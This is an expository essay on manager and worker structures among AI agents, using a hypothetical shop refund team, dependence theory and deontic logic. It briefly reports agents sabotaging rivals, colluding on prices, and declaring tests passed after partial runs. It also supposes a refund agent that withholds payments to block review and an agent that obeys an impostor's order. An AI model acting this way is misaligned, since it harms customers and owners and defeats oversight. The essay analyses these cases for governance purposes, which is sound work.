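# Authority and Command Among AI Agents

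## Putting one AI agent in charge of another

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most agents today combine a large language model, which produces text, with software that turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database or issuing a payment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as planning how to make progress, acting with its tools, observing the outcome and starting again. Their definition excludes a program that answers one question and stops.

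A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or information, for example by exchanging messages or writing to the same file. Two running copies of one model count as two agents if each has its own context, which is the text the model takes in before it produces its next output.

When several agents share a task, one way to settle which agent does what is to put one agent in charge. This agent is the manager agent (developers also say "orchestrator" or "supervisor"), and the agents under it are worker agents. A worker agent that the manager creates is a subagent. "Manager" and "worker" are roles, which are positions in an organisation with their own goals, duties and rights that different agents can fill. The same model can manage in one run and work under a manager in the next, with different instructions and tools each time.

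Writers on the subject say that agents "decide", "obey" and "refuse". Reid and colleagues use such words only to describe patterns of behaviour. They say an agent "plans" if it produces the kind of output people associate with planning, whether or not it has any understanding or intent.

### The refund team

Suppose the owner of an online kitchenware shop has set up three agents: a manager, a refund agent, and a reviewer that checks the refund agent's work. The refund agent and the reviewer both answer to the manager. The owner's policy is to refund goods that arrive damaged if the customer complains within 30 days, but any refund above $100 needs the owner's approval. A task passes through the team as follows.

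1. The owner tells the manager agent to deal with the day's refund requests and report what it has paid out. One request comes from a customer whose $60 kettle arrived cracked.
2. The manager agent writes an instruction for the refund agent: look up the purchase, apply the policy, draft a reply and report back. In practice the manager's model produces a call to a tool, and the surrounding software starts the refund agent with that instruction as its input.
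3. The refund agent finds the purchase, compares the complaint with the policy and proposes a $60 refund. It returns the proposal and a draft reply, and leaves out most of what it read on the way.
4. The manager agent gives the draft to the reviewer agent, which finds that it also promises a free replacement. The policy allows no such thing. The manager sends the draft back, and the refund agent corrects it.
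5. The manager agent tells the refund agent to pay the customer and send the reply. It then reports one refund of $60 to the owner.

The shop is invented, but developers have published designs for each part of the team. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that has a second agent look up purchases. A full purchase history can add more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the support agent's context, and most of it is irrelevant to the customer's problem, so the second agent passes back only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a reviewer that checks each draft reply to a customer for accuracy and tone, confirms that it answers every issue the customer raised, and returns a faulty draft with a note of the exact problem.

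This arrangement keeps each agent's context short but also limits the information each agent has. The manager agent has only the refund agent's report about the kettle. The refund agent gets the owner's wishes only from its standing instructions and the manager's message. If neither includes the $100 limit, the refund agent has no way to respect it. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

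An agent that passes on a task does not always stay in charge of it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, distinguishes two designs. In a manager-style workflow, the main agent calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer. In a handoff, a specialist takes over the next response. The guide's example is a triage agent that can hand a conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent. Only the manager-style workflow puts one agent in charge of another as this section uses the phrase.

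### Other ways to coordinate agents

*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adopts Malone and Crowston's definition of coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. Command is one way to do this. Horling and Lesser's *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (2005) describes eight forms of organisation besides the hierarchy: holarchies (groups nested inside larger groups), coalitions, teams, congregations, societies, federations, markets and matrix organisations. It concludes that each form has strengths and weaknesses, and that the choice between them can measurably affect a system's performance.

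Command, unlike the other methods, requires the worker agent to accept tasks it did not choose and the manager agent to divide the work sensibly and judge the results.

**Bidding.** *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) specified the classic design, the Contract Net, for networks of cooperating computers. A computer with a task to assign sends the others an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The announcer compares the bids and awards the contract. In Smith's example, the task is to collect sensor data for a map of vehicle traffic. Each sensor computer bids to the nearest announcer, and each announcer picks bidders that cover its area with a good mix of sensors, so both sides do some of the choosing.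 Bidding requires every agent to assess its own fitness for a task and report it accurately.

Smith called the two parties "manager" and "contractor", but these roles last only as long as the contract. A computer can be a manager in one contract and a contractor in another at the same time. Within a contract, the relation looks much like command, except that an agent comes under a manager by bidding for the work. Bids are binding, so the winner cannot decline the award. The contractor reports its results to the manager. The manager can end the contract, and the contractor then stops work and ends any subcontracts.

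**Shared rules.** Agents can also work without a coordinator if they all follow the same rules, such as rules for using a common file of findings. Every agent then has to know the rules and apply them the same way, including the rule for when to stop. Anthropic reports that agents in such systems may duplicate work or respond to each other's entries endlessly.

**Payment.** A designer can attach a price or reward to each task and let the agents choose. The agents must weigh rewards against costs, and the designer must set rewards that match the real goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

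Agents can discuss a question and then decide by majority vote. For this to work well, each agent must tell the group what it alone knows, and the others must give that information its proper weight. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents, dividing the facts so that the evidence all four held favoured the wrong option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

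The usual argument for command is that it settles who guides whom. According to *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, clear authority and fixed channels of communication reduce the indecision that can arise in a team of equals. Anthropic similarly found in 2026 that its agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool, with a defined request and response, but had trouble when they had to work as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. This finding is about current models and may not hold for later ones.

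### Predictable and governable

Someone who sets up a command structure usually wants the group of agents to be predictable and governable. The group is predictable if an observer can work out what it will do from its structure and orders. It is governable if a responsible party can direct, inspect, correct and stop what the agents do.

A group of agents can be predictable and still be hard to control. Suppose that on a busy day the shop runs twenty copies of the refund agent, and every copy accepts any photograph of a broken kettle as proof of damage. The team is highly predictable, because any customer who sends such a picture, even one copied from the internet, gets $60. But if the agents can pay without approval and keep no record of their reasons, the owner can neither find the bad payments nor prevent the next one.

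Anthropic has observed uniform mistakes of this kind and found that agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to act alike. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and one run ended with 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs.

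Conversely, a team can be governable even when its agents are unpredictable. The refund agent may propose a full refund for one cracked kettle and half the price for the next, so the owner can't tell in advance what it will do. The team is still governable if every proposal waits for the owner's approval and the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off, though this takes up the owner's time. Reid and colleagues point out that oversight works only while the reviewer can keep up with the agents' decisions and understand them, and that more agents produce more actions and messages.

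They say that governing agents depends on four practices. In the shop, attribution means tracing a wrong refund to the agent or person that caused it. Authorisation means making sure each agent acts within a mandate from someone entitled to give it. Oversight means that a person can see what the agents are doing and intervene, and evaluation means checking, before and after launch, that the team is fit for its purpose. They add that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. A manager agent may make all this easier by giving the owner one place to send instructions and ask for reports, but it is also another agent that the owner has to govern.

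### From coded to learned responses

Researchers were designing hierarchies of artificial agents long before language models existed. In most of those systems, a programmer had written the subordinate's responses to orders, so they were rarely surprising. In Smith's Contract Net, for example, a manager can skip the bidding and send a "directed" award, which is close to an order, if the right computer for a task is already known. The receiving computer refuses if it does not meet the stated conditions or lacks the procedures for that type of task. Otherwise it accepts or refuses according to criteria the programmer has supplied for the task. A refusal must include a reason, such as "INELIGIBLE".

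A language model's response to an instruction comes from training on very large amounts of text and further training on tasks, and it depends on everything else in the context. No passage of code specifies it. As a result, according to Reid and colleagues, models are sensitive to small changes in wording and lose track of the task as the context grows. The designer of a command structure made of language models therefore did not write the part that determines how the agents respond to instructions, and cannot simply look it up.

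According to Anthropic, a common failure of agents that test another agent's work is to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. Anthropic's remedy is to tell the agent explicitly that it must run the complete set of tests before marking the work as passed, an emphasis that a conventional program for running tests doesn't need.

The response also changes from one model to the next. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, for instance by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. Each model was tested in 120 runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. No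 agent had authority over another, so the experiment does not measure obedience to a manager. But it does show that different models can behave very differently under the same instructions and in the same structure. The shop owner who moves the refund agent to a new model may find it behaves differently under the same manager.

Writing a hierarchy into the agents' instructions may also achieve less than a designer expects. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, one version of the instructions made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were about as bad as those from groups without a chief executive. This comparison covers only the finished games, so the agents may have followed their assignments faithfully and still built a poor game.

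### How common the design is

By 2026 the manager-and-workers design had become a standard feature of tools for building agents. Anthropic recommends it as the starting point for most uses. Its coding agent, Claude Code, comes with ready-made subagents, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent calls on them automatically when a task fits. One of them can search code but cannot change it. Someone who uses Claude Code may therefore have one agent directing another without having asked for it. By contrast, teams of agents that share a task list and send each other messages are off by default, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes them as experimental.

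Other companies offer much the same thing. In OpenAI's service for building agents, a developer can change one setting to give the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. LangChain, which publishes software for building agents, teaches the design through an example in which a supervisor agent coordinates a calendar agent and an email agent. LangChain says that in its version with subagents, all routing passes through the main agent.

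Although these tools are available, Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connect several agents. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding agents already create workers for parts of a task. Some of the tightly restricted systems that deal with customers, as the refund team does, also combined several agents in stages. A router agent might pass a query to a specialist, for example, but often only one agent was active at a time. Cost may partly explain why few organisations connect agents. Anthropic reports that systems with several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, and that some teams spent months building one before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well.

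## Power and authority

An agent's power over another agent is its ability to change what the other does, whatever gives it that ability. Being called the manager does not by itself determine how much power an agent has. Authority is power that an organisation's rules attach to a role, so that orders from any agent in the role bind the agents below it. Sharpanskykh, in *Authority and its Implementation in Enterprise Information Systems*, makes a similar distinction between authority and influence in human organisations. Authority is formal and usually belongs to a position, which may carry the right to promote people or impose sanctions. Influence has no formal basis and comes from sources such as technical knowledge, skill or access to resources.

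### Power as dependence

In the 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and others explained power among artificial agents in terms of what they need from each other. In *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sichman and Demazeau (2001) turned this dependence theory into a procedure that an agent can run. Agent A depends on agent B if B can help A reach a goal or prevent A from reaching it. B then has power over A.

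To work out who depends on whom, an agent keeps a record of each agent's goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and its plans. Agent B depends on agent A for an action if four conditions hold:

1. There is a plan that achieves B's goal.
2. The plan requires the action.
3. B cannot perform the action.
4. A can perform it.

Suppose the manager agent in the kitchenware shop has the goal of getting $60 to the customer with the cracked kettle, and only the refund agent can use the payment system. The manager then depends on the refund agent, so the refund agent has power over its own manager. This is possible because none of the four conditions involves rank.

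Sichman and Demazeau apply the same test to resources. An agent that needs a word translated can ask a bilingual agent to translate it, or borrow that agent's dictionary and translate the word itself. They treat the two kinds of dependence separately because lending a dictionary interrupts the lender less than translating does. The refund agent could likewise make the payment or lend the manager its payment password. Unlike the agent that borrows a dictionary, the manager could keep a copy of the password and stop depending on the refund agent.

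An agent has less power over those who depend on it when they have alternatives. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) distinguishes needing any one of several agents from needing all of them. If twenty copies of the refund agent can pay customers, the manager can turn to another copy when one fails, so no single copy has much power over the manager. If every payment needs both the refund agent and the reviewer, either can block it.

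One agent can depend on another without either knowing it, because dependence is determined by what agents can do. But agents act on their beliefs, and the 2022 paper points out that these may be wrong. An agent may rely on another that cannot help, or ask for help with something it could do alone. An agent that does not know it has a power cannot use it deliberately.

### Power to act and power over others

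*Power to* do something is an ability, whereas *power over* someone is a relation between two parties. *Grounding power on actions and mental attitudes*, by Lorini, Herzig and colleagues, defines both in a formal logic. An agent has the power to perform an action if it can perform the action and will succeed whenever it intends to, whatever the other agents do. In this sense, the refund agent has the power to pay customers only if no other agent can block its payments.

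In the same logic, agent *i* has power over agent *j* with respect to action *a* if *i* can knowingly bring it about that *j* intends to do *a*. The formula is:

PosPowerOver(*i*, *j*, *a*) = Power(*i*, Goal<sub>*j*</sub>(*j* does *a*))

A matching definition covers getting *j* to intend not to do *a*. Power(*i*, φ) means that *i* has an available choice that it correctly believes would make φ true, and that φ is not bound to come true anyway. A thief who knows that a treasure is behind one of two doors, but not which one, lacks the power to get it, even though opening the right door would be enough.

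*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarises Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power as the extent to which one party can make another act differently from how it would have acted anyway. A worker's obedience therefore doesn't by itself show that its manager has power over it. If a refund agent would have refunded a kettle without the manager's order, the refund is no evidence of the manager's power. A test has to compare what the worker does with the order and without it.

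Lorini and colleagues note that some writers define power over another agent as that agent's dependence, while others define it as the ability to influence that agent's intentions. Dependence can lead to influence, because an agent that knows another depends on it can make threats or offers. For example, a refund agent that alone can use the payment system could refuse to pay anyone until the manager stops sending its drafts to the reviewer.

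### The five bases of power

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of one person's power over another. Some apply to software agents better than others.

| Base | What it rests on among people | Counterpart among software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The belief that the other person can give one something | A manager can give a worker a higher score or more resources, if the worker's behaviour responds to them |
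| Coercive | The belief that the other person can punish | A manager can cut a worker's budget or threaten to replace it, on the same condition |
| Legitimate | Acceptance that the other person has a right to give orders | Standing instructions name the manager, and the worker's model has learned to follow instructions |
| Referent | Respect for the other person and a wish to be like them | No clear counterpart, though a title such as "Mentor" may affect a model that learned from human writing |
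| Expert | The belief that the other person knows more | A worker defers to an agent that its instructions describe as a specialist |

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested titles that stand for legitimate, referent and expert power. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better, a question that seldom has a correct answer. One agent was named "General Public" and spoke first. The other had one of nine titles, including Judge and Foreman (legitimate), Leader and Mentor (referent), and Expert and Attorney (expert). Apart from the title, both had the same instructions. The study measured how often General Public's choice matched the one the titled agent made after its first turn.

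With GPT-4o and one set of 80 examples, agreement rose by 2 or 3 percentage points between the first and fourth turns for legitimate (formal) titles, and by 7 or 8 points for the other kinds. Choi and colleagues conclude that formal titles have the weakest effect. Their figures for a second model, DeepSeek R1, hardly support this, since agreement rose by an average of 8 to 12 points for every kind of title. Their grouping is also debatable because they count "Supervisor" as a referent title, although it is a formal post in most companies.

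A second experiment kept the conversation the same and changed only the second agent's title. With GPT-4o and the same 80 examples, a second agent also named General Public agreed with the first speaker's opening choice 91% of the time. With a title, it agreed only 54% to 74% of the time. Choi and colleagues infer that the titled agents prevailed mainly by holding their positions while the untitled agent gave in. Neither agent could give the other an order, so these results are about influence rather than authority.

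### When a message counts as an order

Legitimate power in French and Raven's sense depends on what the subordinate accepts. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analysed a different kind, institutionalised power, which depends on the rules of an institution. The idea is close to the philosopher John Searle's formula, which *Governing Governance* (2017) gives as "A counts-as B in a context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as money in a particular society, so whoever holds it can buy things.

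Under the shop's rules, the message "pay this customer $60" counts as a payment order if it comes from the agent in the manager role, and the refund agent is then obliged to pay. A customer can write the same sentence in a complaint without creating any obligation. Lawyers call the refund agent's side of this relation a liability, according to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025). A liability means that another party can change the agent's legal or organisational position by acting.

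In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot wrote such rules as a computer program for NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital goods. They call an act valid if the agent had the institutional power to perform it at that moment. A consumer's message accepting a price quote is valid only if a merchant issued the quote validly and it has not expired. A valid acceptance creates a contract, and the consumer must then pay, but an invalid acceptance with the same wording creates no contract. Powers depend on roles, so if the merchant stops being a merchant, the consumer can no longer validly accept its quote.

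Some powers create further powers. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, give the example of officials who can appoint others to roles that have powers of their own. A manager agent that can appoint a deputy has this kind of power, and the logic of delegation, which the next section covers, has to account for it.

Institutional power is separate from permission and from practical ability. Artikis and Sergot use an example from the philosopher David Makinson, in which a church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. A priest who performs the ceremony without the promise breaks the rule and may face a penalty, but the couple are still married. Jones and Sergot add that a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power to marry people.

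The NetBill rules separate permission from power in both directions. In one version, a merchant may send a consumer up to ten unrequested price quotes. Further quotes are forbidden and can lead to a fine, but they are still valid, so the consumer can accept them. After a hundred, the merchant also loses the power to issue quotes. In a stricter version, only requested quotes are valid. The merchant may still send a few unrequested ones as advertising, but the consumer cannot turn them into a contract.

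Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, study cases where an agent has either the power or the ability to act, but not both. In their example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, it loses the power to sell, but it can go on selling the goods because they are still on its premises. Marino and colleagues call this an illegitimate ability. If the broker has sold the goods but the rules still list it as entitled to sell them, it has an ungrounded power, which it cannot exercise.

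They prove that, in their model, changing the rules never changes what agents are able to do. An owner who wants to remove an illegitimate ability without granting the agent more power must therefore change the system itself, for example by taking back the goods. The owner can remove an ungrounded power by deleting it from the rules. The proof relies on the modelling choice that rules record who has which power but never block an action. If the shop's payment software checked the rules before every payment, a new rule could remove an ability at once. The later section on permissions covers how often authority and ability differ in real coding agents.

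### Four hard cases in the refund team

Suppose the owner's rules put the manager agent in charge and let it suspend the refund agent, but the software has no function to suspend an agent. The manager's power to suspend is then ungrounded. It can still issue valid orders, and the refund agent is obliged to carry them out. But if the refund agent starts paying customers before the reviewer has checked its drafts, the manager can only repeat the order to wait. The manager has authority, but whether it has any power depends on how the refund agent's model responds to instructions.

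The refund agent is in the opposite position if it alone holds the payment credentials. It has no title, but the manager depends on it for every payment. This can be harmless, since most teams rely on specialists. It is more dangerous if the rules require the manager to approve each payment but the payment system does not check for that approval. The refund agent can then make payments it has no authority to make. Repeating the rule to the agent does not remove this ability, so the owner has to change the payment system or take away the credentials.

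Now suppose the refund agent receives a message from the "Head of Payment Compliance" telling it to pay $90 to a certain account. The shop has no such role, so the message is invalid and creates no obligation, but the agent pays anyway. The sender may well have had legitimate power in French and Raven's terms, because the agent treated it as entitled to give orders, but it had none in Jones and Sergot's terms. The difference matters because the owner wants the agent to follow the real manager and ignore impostors. An agent that obeys any official-sounding message will pass a test that uses only genuine orders, so the owner also has to test it with false ones. The agent also needs a reliable way to tell which messages come from the manager.

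Suppose the owner has forbidden the manager to order a payment before the reviewer has checked the draft, but the manager does so anyway. If the shop's rules work like those of Makinson's church, the order is still valid and the refund agent must pay, though the manager has broken a rule. The owner could instead make the reviewer's check a condition of the manager's power to order payments, in which case an order without the check would be void.

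The choice determines which agent has to do the checking. Under the first rule, the refund agent can act on any order from the manager, and the owner deals with violations afterwards. Under the second, the refund agent is obliged to follow the order only if the review took place, so it has to check that first. This takes time, but it prevents bad payments if the agent checks properly. The second rule suits the $100 limit better, since the shop may never recover the money from a large mistaken refund.

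### Four sources of a superior's hold

A manager agent can direct a worker through binding rules, learned obedience, sanctions or control over permissions. The last three correspond to the ways one person can shape another's behaviour, according to *Automatic Authorities* (2024). Learned obedience corresponds to influencing the other person's beliefs and desires, sanctions to making their life go better or worse, and control over permissions to altering their options.

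Sanctions include French and Raven's reward and coercive power, and they work only if the worker's behaviour responds to what the manager can give or take away. Control over permissions changes what the worker can do. If a manager can grant or withdraw the use of a tool, the worker depends on the manager, in Sichman and Demazeau's sense, for every goal that requires the tool.

Learned obedience takes the place of beliefs and desires. Training teaches a language model to follow instructions and may also make it defer to titles and claims of expertise. The manager benefits from this tendency without having to produce it, as does the impostor from Payment Compliance.

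Unlike the other three, binding rules determine which messages create obligations and for whom. These obligations hold even if the worker ignores the message. Without binding rules, the owner could still say that the refund agent did what the manager wanted, but not that it should have, and would have no standard for deciding which agent was at fault.

These sources differ in how easily the owner can inspect them. The owner can read the rules and the list of permissions, but has to test a model to find out whether it obeys or responds to sanctions, and the results may change with the next model. A team that relies only on its workers' obedience is therefore harder to predict than one in which permissions also limit what a disobedient worker can do.

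### Can authority be imposed?

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 as a framework for software agents that look after computers in data centres. It holds that no one can impose authority on an autonomous agent. Its basic principle is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. In the theory, a promise is an agent's statement of what it intends to do, and *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) stresses that it is neither a guarantee nor an obligation. The agent either decides for itself or can veto outside suggestions.

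Burgess (2026) argues in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that anything one agent offers another, including information or a request, has an effect only if the receiver has promised to accept it. If the offer and the acceptance differ, only their overlap has an effect. The receiver therefore has the final say over the outcome, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle. An instruction that the receiver has not agreed to accept is an "imposition". Burgess compares it to throwing someone a ball without warning, and considers it generally ineffective for getting cooperation because the receiver may not notice it or may have no reason to comply. Agents can form a hierarchy only if each promises to follow the leader.

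An earlier paper on the theory, *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014), describes impositions more mildly, as attempts to induce voluntary cooperation. They go onto the receiver's to-do list, and the receiver acts on them according to its own preferences, which take into account its reputation and other agents' trust in it. On either account, the manager's title has no effect unless the worker goes along with it.

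This is a good argument about whether orders have any effect, but a weaker one about whether they bind. Burgess says that autonomous agents cannot trade obligations that they must fulfil. But agents can breach the obligations in Artikis and Sergot's program, which includes penalties for those that do. If the refund agent ignores a valid order, the order has failed to change its behaviour, but the owner can still identify the breach and correct the agent.

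The argument about effects also assumes that acceptance comes from within the agent and that the designer cannot control it. But the shop owner chooses the refund agent's model, writes the standing instruction to follow the manager, tests whether the agent follows it, and can replace the agent if it does not. The owner therefore arranged any "promise" the refund agent has made to accept the manager's orders. Similarly, in Smith's Contract Net, the programmer supplied a computer's grounds for refusing a task. Burgess contrasts autonomous agents with fully subordinated machines under remote control. A worker agent built on a language model falls between the two, because training and instructions make it likely to accept orders but do not guarantee that it will.

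Permissions work whether or not the worker accepts them. If the payment system rejects every refund above $100 that lacks the owner's approval, the refund agent cannot make one, no matter what it has promised or who gives the order. But permissions can only prevent actions. If the refund agent refuses to refund the cracked kettle, withdrawing its permissions does not get the customer paid, and the owner has to give the job to another agent.

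The objection is strongest when the worker belongs to someone else. For example, the manager agent might ask a courier company's agent for proof that the kettle left the warehouse intact. The shop owner did not choose the courier agent's model, cannot rewrite its instructions and does not control its permissions. If the courier company has not agreed to answer such requests, the manager can ask or offer something in return, but it cannot give an order.

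## How an order becomes an obligation

When the manager agent in the kitchenware shop orders a refund, the refund agent gains a new duty if the manager has authority. The order itself moves no money and leaves the refund agent's tools unchanged. Logicians describe this change in duty with deontic logic, a formal language with a symbol for "it is obligatory that".

Yamada's *Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations* starts with an office on a hot day. An employee can open the window, turn on the air conditioner or ignore the heat. Then the boss commands the employee to open the window. All three choices are still possible, but only opening the window is now permissible. Yamada models this by removing every outcome with a closed window from the permitted outcomes, but not from the possible ones. Commands therefore usually create obligations, and the exceptions are some commands about what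 the recipient may or must do. Yamada's *Acts of Requesting in Dynamic Logic of Knowledge and Obligation* (2011) acknowledges that this approach takes the boss's authority for granted.

### Delegation with and without authority

Grossi, Dignum and colleagues (2005), in *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems*, put the authority into the model. They treat an organisation as a set of roles joined by three kinds of link, called power, coordination and control. Their "power" is a form of authority, because it belongs to a role. The logic uses these symbols:

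| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
| rea(*a*, *r*) | Agent *a* plays role *r* |
| Power(*r*, *s*) | The agent in role *r* can delegate goals to the agent in role *s* |
| Coordination(*r*, *s*) | The agent in role *s* has access to the information available to the agent in role *r* |
| Control(*r*, *s*) | The agent in role *r* monitors the agent in role *s* and must step in if it fails |
| G<sub>*a*</sub> φ | Agent *a* has the goal φ |
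| K<sub>*a*</sub> φ | Agent *a* knows that φ is true |
| O<sub>*a*</sub> φ | Agent *a* is obliged to achieve φ |
| [α] φ | After action α, φ is bound to be true |
| ∧, ¬, → | "And", "not", "if … then" |

Without any links, delegation achieves very little. An agent can delegate only a goal that it has itself, and nothing definite follows for the recipient, just as a customer's demand for $60 does not oblige the refund agent to pay. With a power link, the same act creates an obligation:

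(Power(*r*, *s*) ∧ rea(*a*, *r*) ∧ rea(*b*, *s*)) → [delegate(*a*, *b*, φ)] O<sub>*b*</sub> φ

If role *r* has power over role *s*, an agent *a* playing *r* can oblige an agent *b* playing *s* to achieve φ by delegating φ to it. Grossi and colleagues call this a "your wish is my command" principle. The principle holds no matter which model plays the manager or how the refund agent reacts.

The links cannot change, because each one holds either in every situation the model describes or in none. A designer who wants to dismiss a manager agent halfway through a task needs a more flexible system, such as Artikis and Sergot's rules for digital sales, in which an agent loses its merchant powers when it stops being a merchant.

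### The refund team, step by step

Grossi and colleagues derive the combined effect of the three links in ten lines. In the refund team, let the manager be *a*, the refund agent *b* and the reviewer *c*. The goal φ is that the customer with the cracked kettle gets $60, which the refund agent's payment would achieve. Suppose the manager's role has power and coordination links to the refund agent's role, and the owner has given the reviewer a control link to that role, so that the reviewer checks payments as well as drafts.

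1. The manager delegates the refund. Because of the power link, the refund agent is now obliged to get the money to the customer (O<sub>*b*</sub> φ). The manager knows this (K<sub>*a*</sub> O<sub>*b*</sub> φ), because the model assumes that agents know the certain effects of delegating, informing and monitoring. The refund agent may not know it yet.
2. The manager informs the refund agent of its obligation. The coordination link guarantees that the message produces knowledge (K<sub>*b*</sub> O<sub>*b*</sub> φ). Without the link, it might not.
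3. The reviewer monitors the refund agent and learns whether it has made the payment. Because of the control link, the reviewer must now achieve φ itself if the customer still lacks the money (¬φ → O<sub>*c*</sub> φ).

The last line of the derivation combines these results. After the three acts, the refund agent has the obligation and knows it. If the reviewer knows that the customer has not received the money, the reviewer also knows that it must itself see to the refund.

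With language-model agents, one message usually completes the first two steps, but the distinction is still useful. If the software restarts the refund agent with an empty context, the obligation remains, but the agent no longer knows about it. The manager then has to repeat the information but does not have to decide again whether to pay.

The derivation has a small formal gap. Its definition of informing covers only plain facts, such as whether the money has arrived, but in the second step the manager has to inform another agent of an obligation. Widening the definition to include obligations would close the gap.

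The third step has a more practical problem. It can give the reviewer a duty it cannot perform, because only the refund agent can use the payment system. Grossi and colleagues assume that every agent has the capabilities its role needs, although they note that delegating a task may also require handing over resources or formal powers. The shop owner could avoid the problem by giving the control link to the manager, which can pass the refund to another copy of the refund agent.

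### When an organisation is sound

Grossi and colleagues call an organisation sound if every power link from a superior role to a subordinate one meets two conditions:

- A path of coordination links leads from the superior role to the subordinate one, either directly or through other roles.
- Some role has a control link to the subordinate role. This may be the superior role itself.

The first condition serves the principle that "ought implies know", which means that an agent that has an obligation should know about it. Suppose the manager wrote its orders to a folder that the refund agent could not open. Each order would create an obligation that the refund agent did not know about, and anyone who predicted the team's behaviour from its chart of authority would be wrong. The second condition provides a fallback if the subordinate fails, because delegation alone gives no other agent a reason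 to act.

A program can check soundness by reading the list of links. But the conditions only ensure that information can arrive, and a manager with a good channel may still fail to use it.

The definition also allows an organisation to count as sound without any information path to the monitor. In the model, a monitor has a duty to check on a worker only if it knows that the worker has an obligation. A manager that monitors its own workers knows what it has ordered, but a reviewer that never receives copies of the orders has no duty to check anything. The shop owner should therefore have the manager send each order to the reviewer as well.

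### Orders that enter the worker's intentions

In this logic, the refund agent can know its duty and still do nothing. In *Social Mental Shaping*, by Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), an order also gives the worker the will to carry it out. The paper uses the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires and goals, and intentions that commit it to act. "Social mental shaping" means the ways roles and other agents change these attitudes.

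In this account, a role comes with its own beliefs, goals and intentions. The goals are optional, so an agent in the role of secretary can decide not to adopt the goal of being friendly with colleagues. The intentions are mandatory, so an agent that plays a role and believes that an intention belongs to that role automatically has that intention.

Authority works in a similar way. Leaving out the symbols for time, the rule is:

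(rel(*i*, *j*) ∧ Int<sup>M</sup><sub>*j*</sub> φ ∧ Bel<sub>*i*</sub> Int<sup>M</sup><sub>*j*</sub> φ) → Int<sub>*i*</sub> φ

Here rel(*i*, *j*) means that worker *i* and superior *j* have a relationship such as secretary and boss, and that both believe they do. Int<sup>M</sup><sub>*j*</sub> φ means that the superior intends φ and has the authority to impose this intention on the worker. Bel<sub>*i*</sub> stands for what the worker believes. If all three conditions hold, the worker intends φ too (Int<sub>*i*</sub> φ).

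Under the rule, a secretary who believes the boss intends a report to be finished by a deadline acquires the same intention, even without an order. An overheard remark could produce that belief as easily as an instruction. If the new intention conflicts with one the secretary already has, the new one takes priority.

This rules out disobedience by definition. The worker can decide whether to enter the relationship, and may have some freedom in how it complies, but it cannot refuse a valid order that it understands but judges harmful. Yamada gives a good reason to keep the obligation separate from the intention. The boss's command stays in force even if the employee refuses or never intends to open the window. If refusing could cancel a command, it would not count as disobedience.

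The model also cannot describe contradictory orders from two superiors. If they impose opposite intentions on one worker, the rule gives the worker both, but another axiom forbids contradictory intentions. Grossi and colleagues likewise adopt a standard axiom under which no agent can have contradictory obligations. Yamada drops that axiom because people can receive conflicting commands from different authorities. In the simplest version of Yamada's logic, a worker with contradictory orders is then obliged to do everything, which is absurd. A refined version attaches each obligation to a pair of agents.

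Both models also require the superior to want what it orders. Panzarasa and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have authority to impose an intention it does not share, but they leave this for later work. That case matters for manager agents, which may just be relaying what the owner wants.

Panzarasa and colleagues argue that a superior cannot usefully command a worker to adopt a goal, because the superior can observe only the worker's behaviour, and goals are loosely tied to it. Intentions are more closely tied to action but no easier to observe, so the shop owner would still have to judge the refund agent by what it does.

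### Orders and requests

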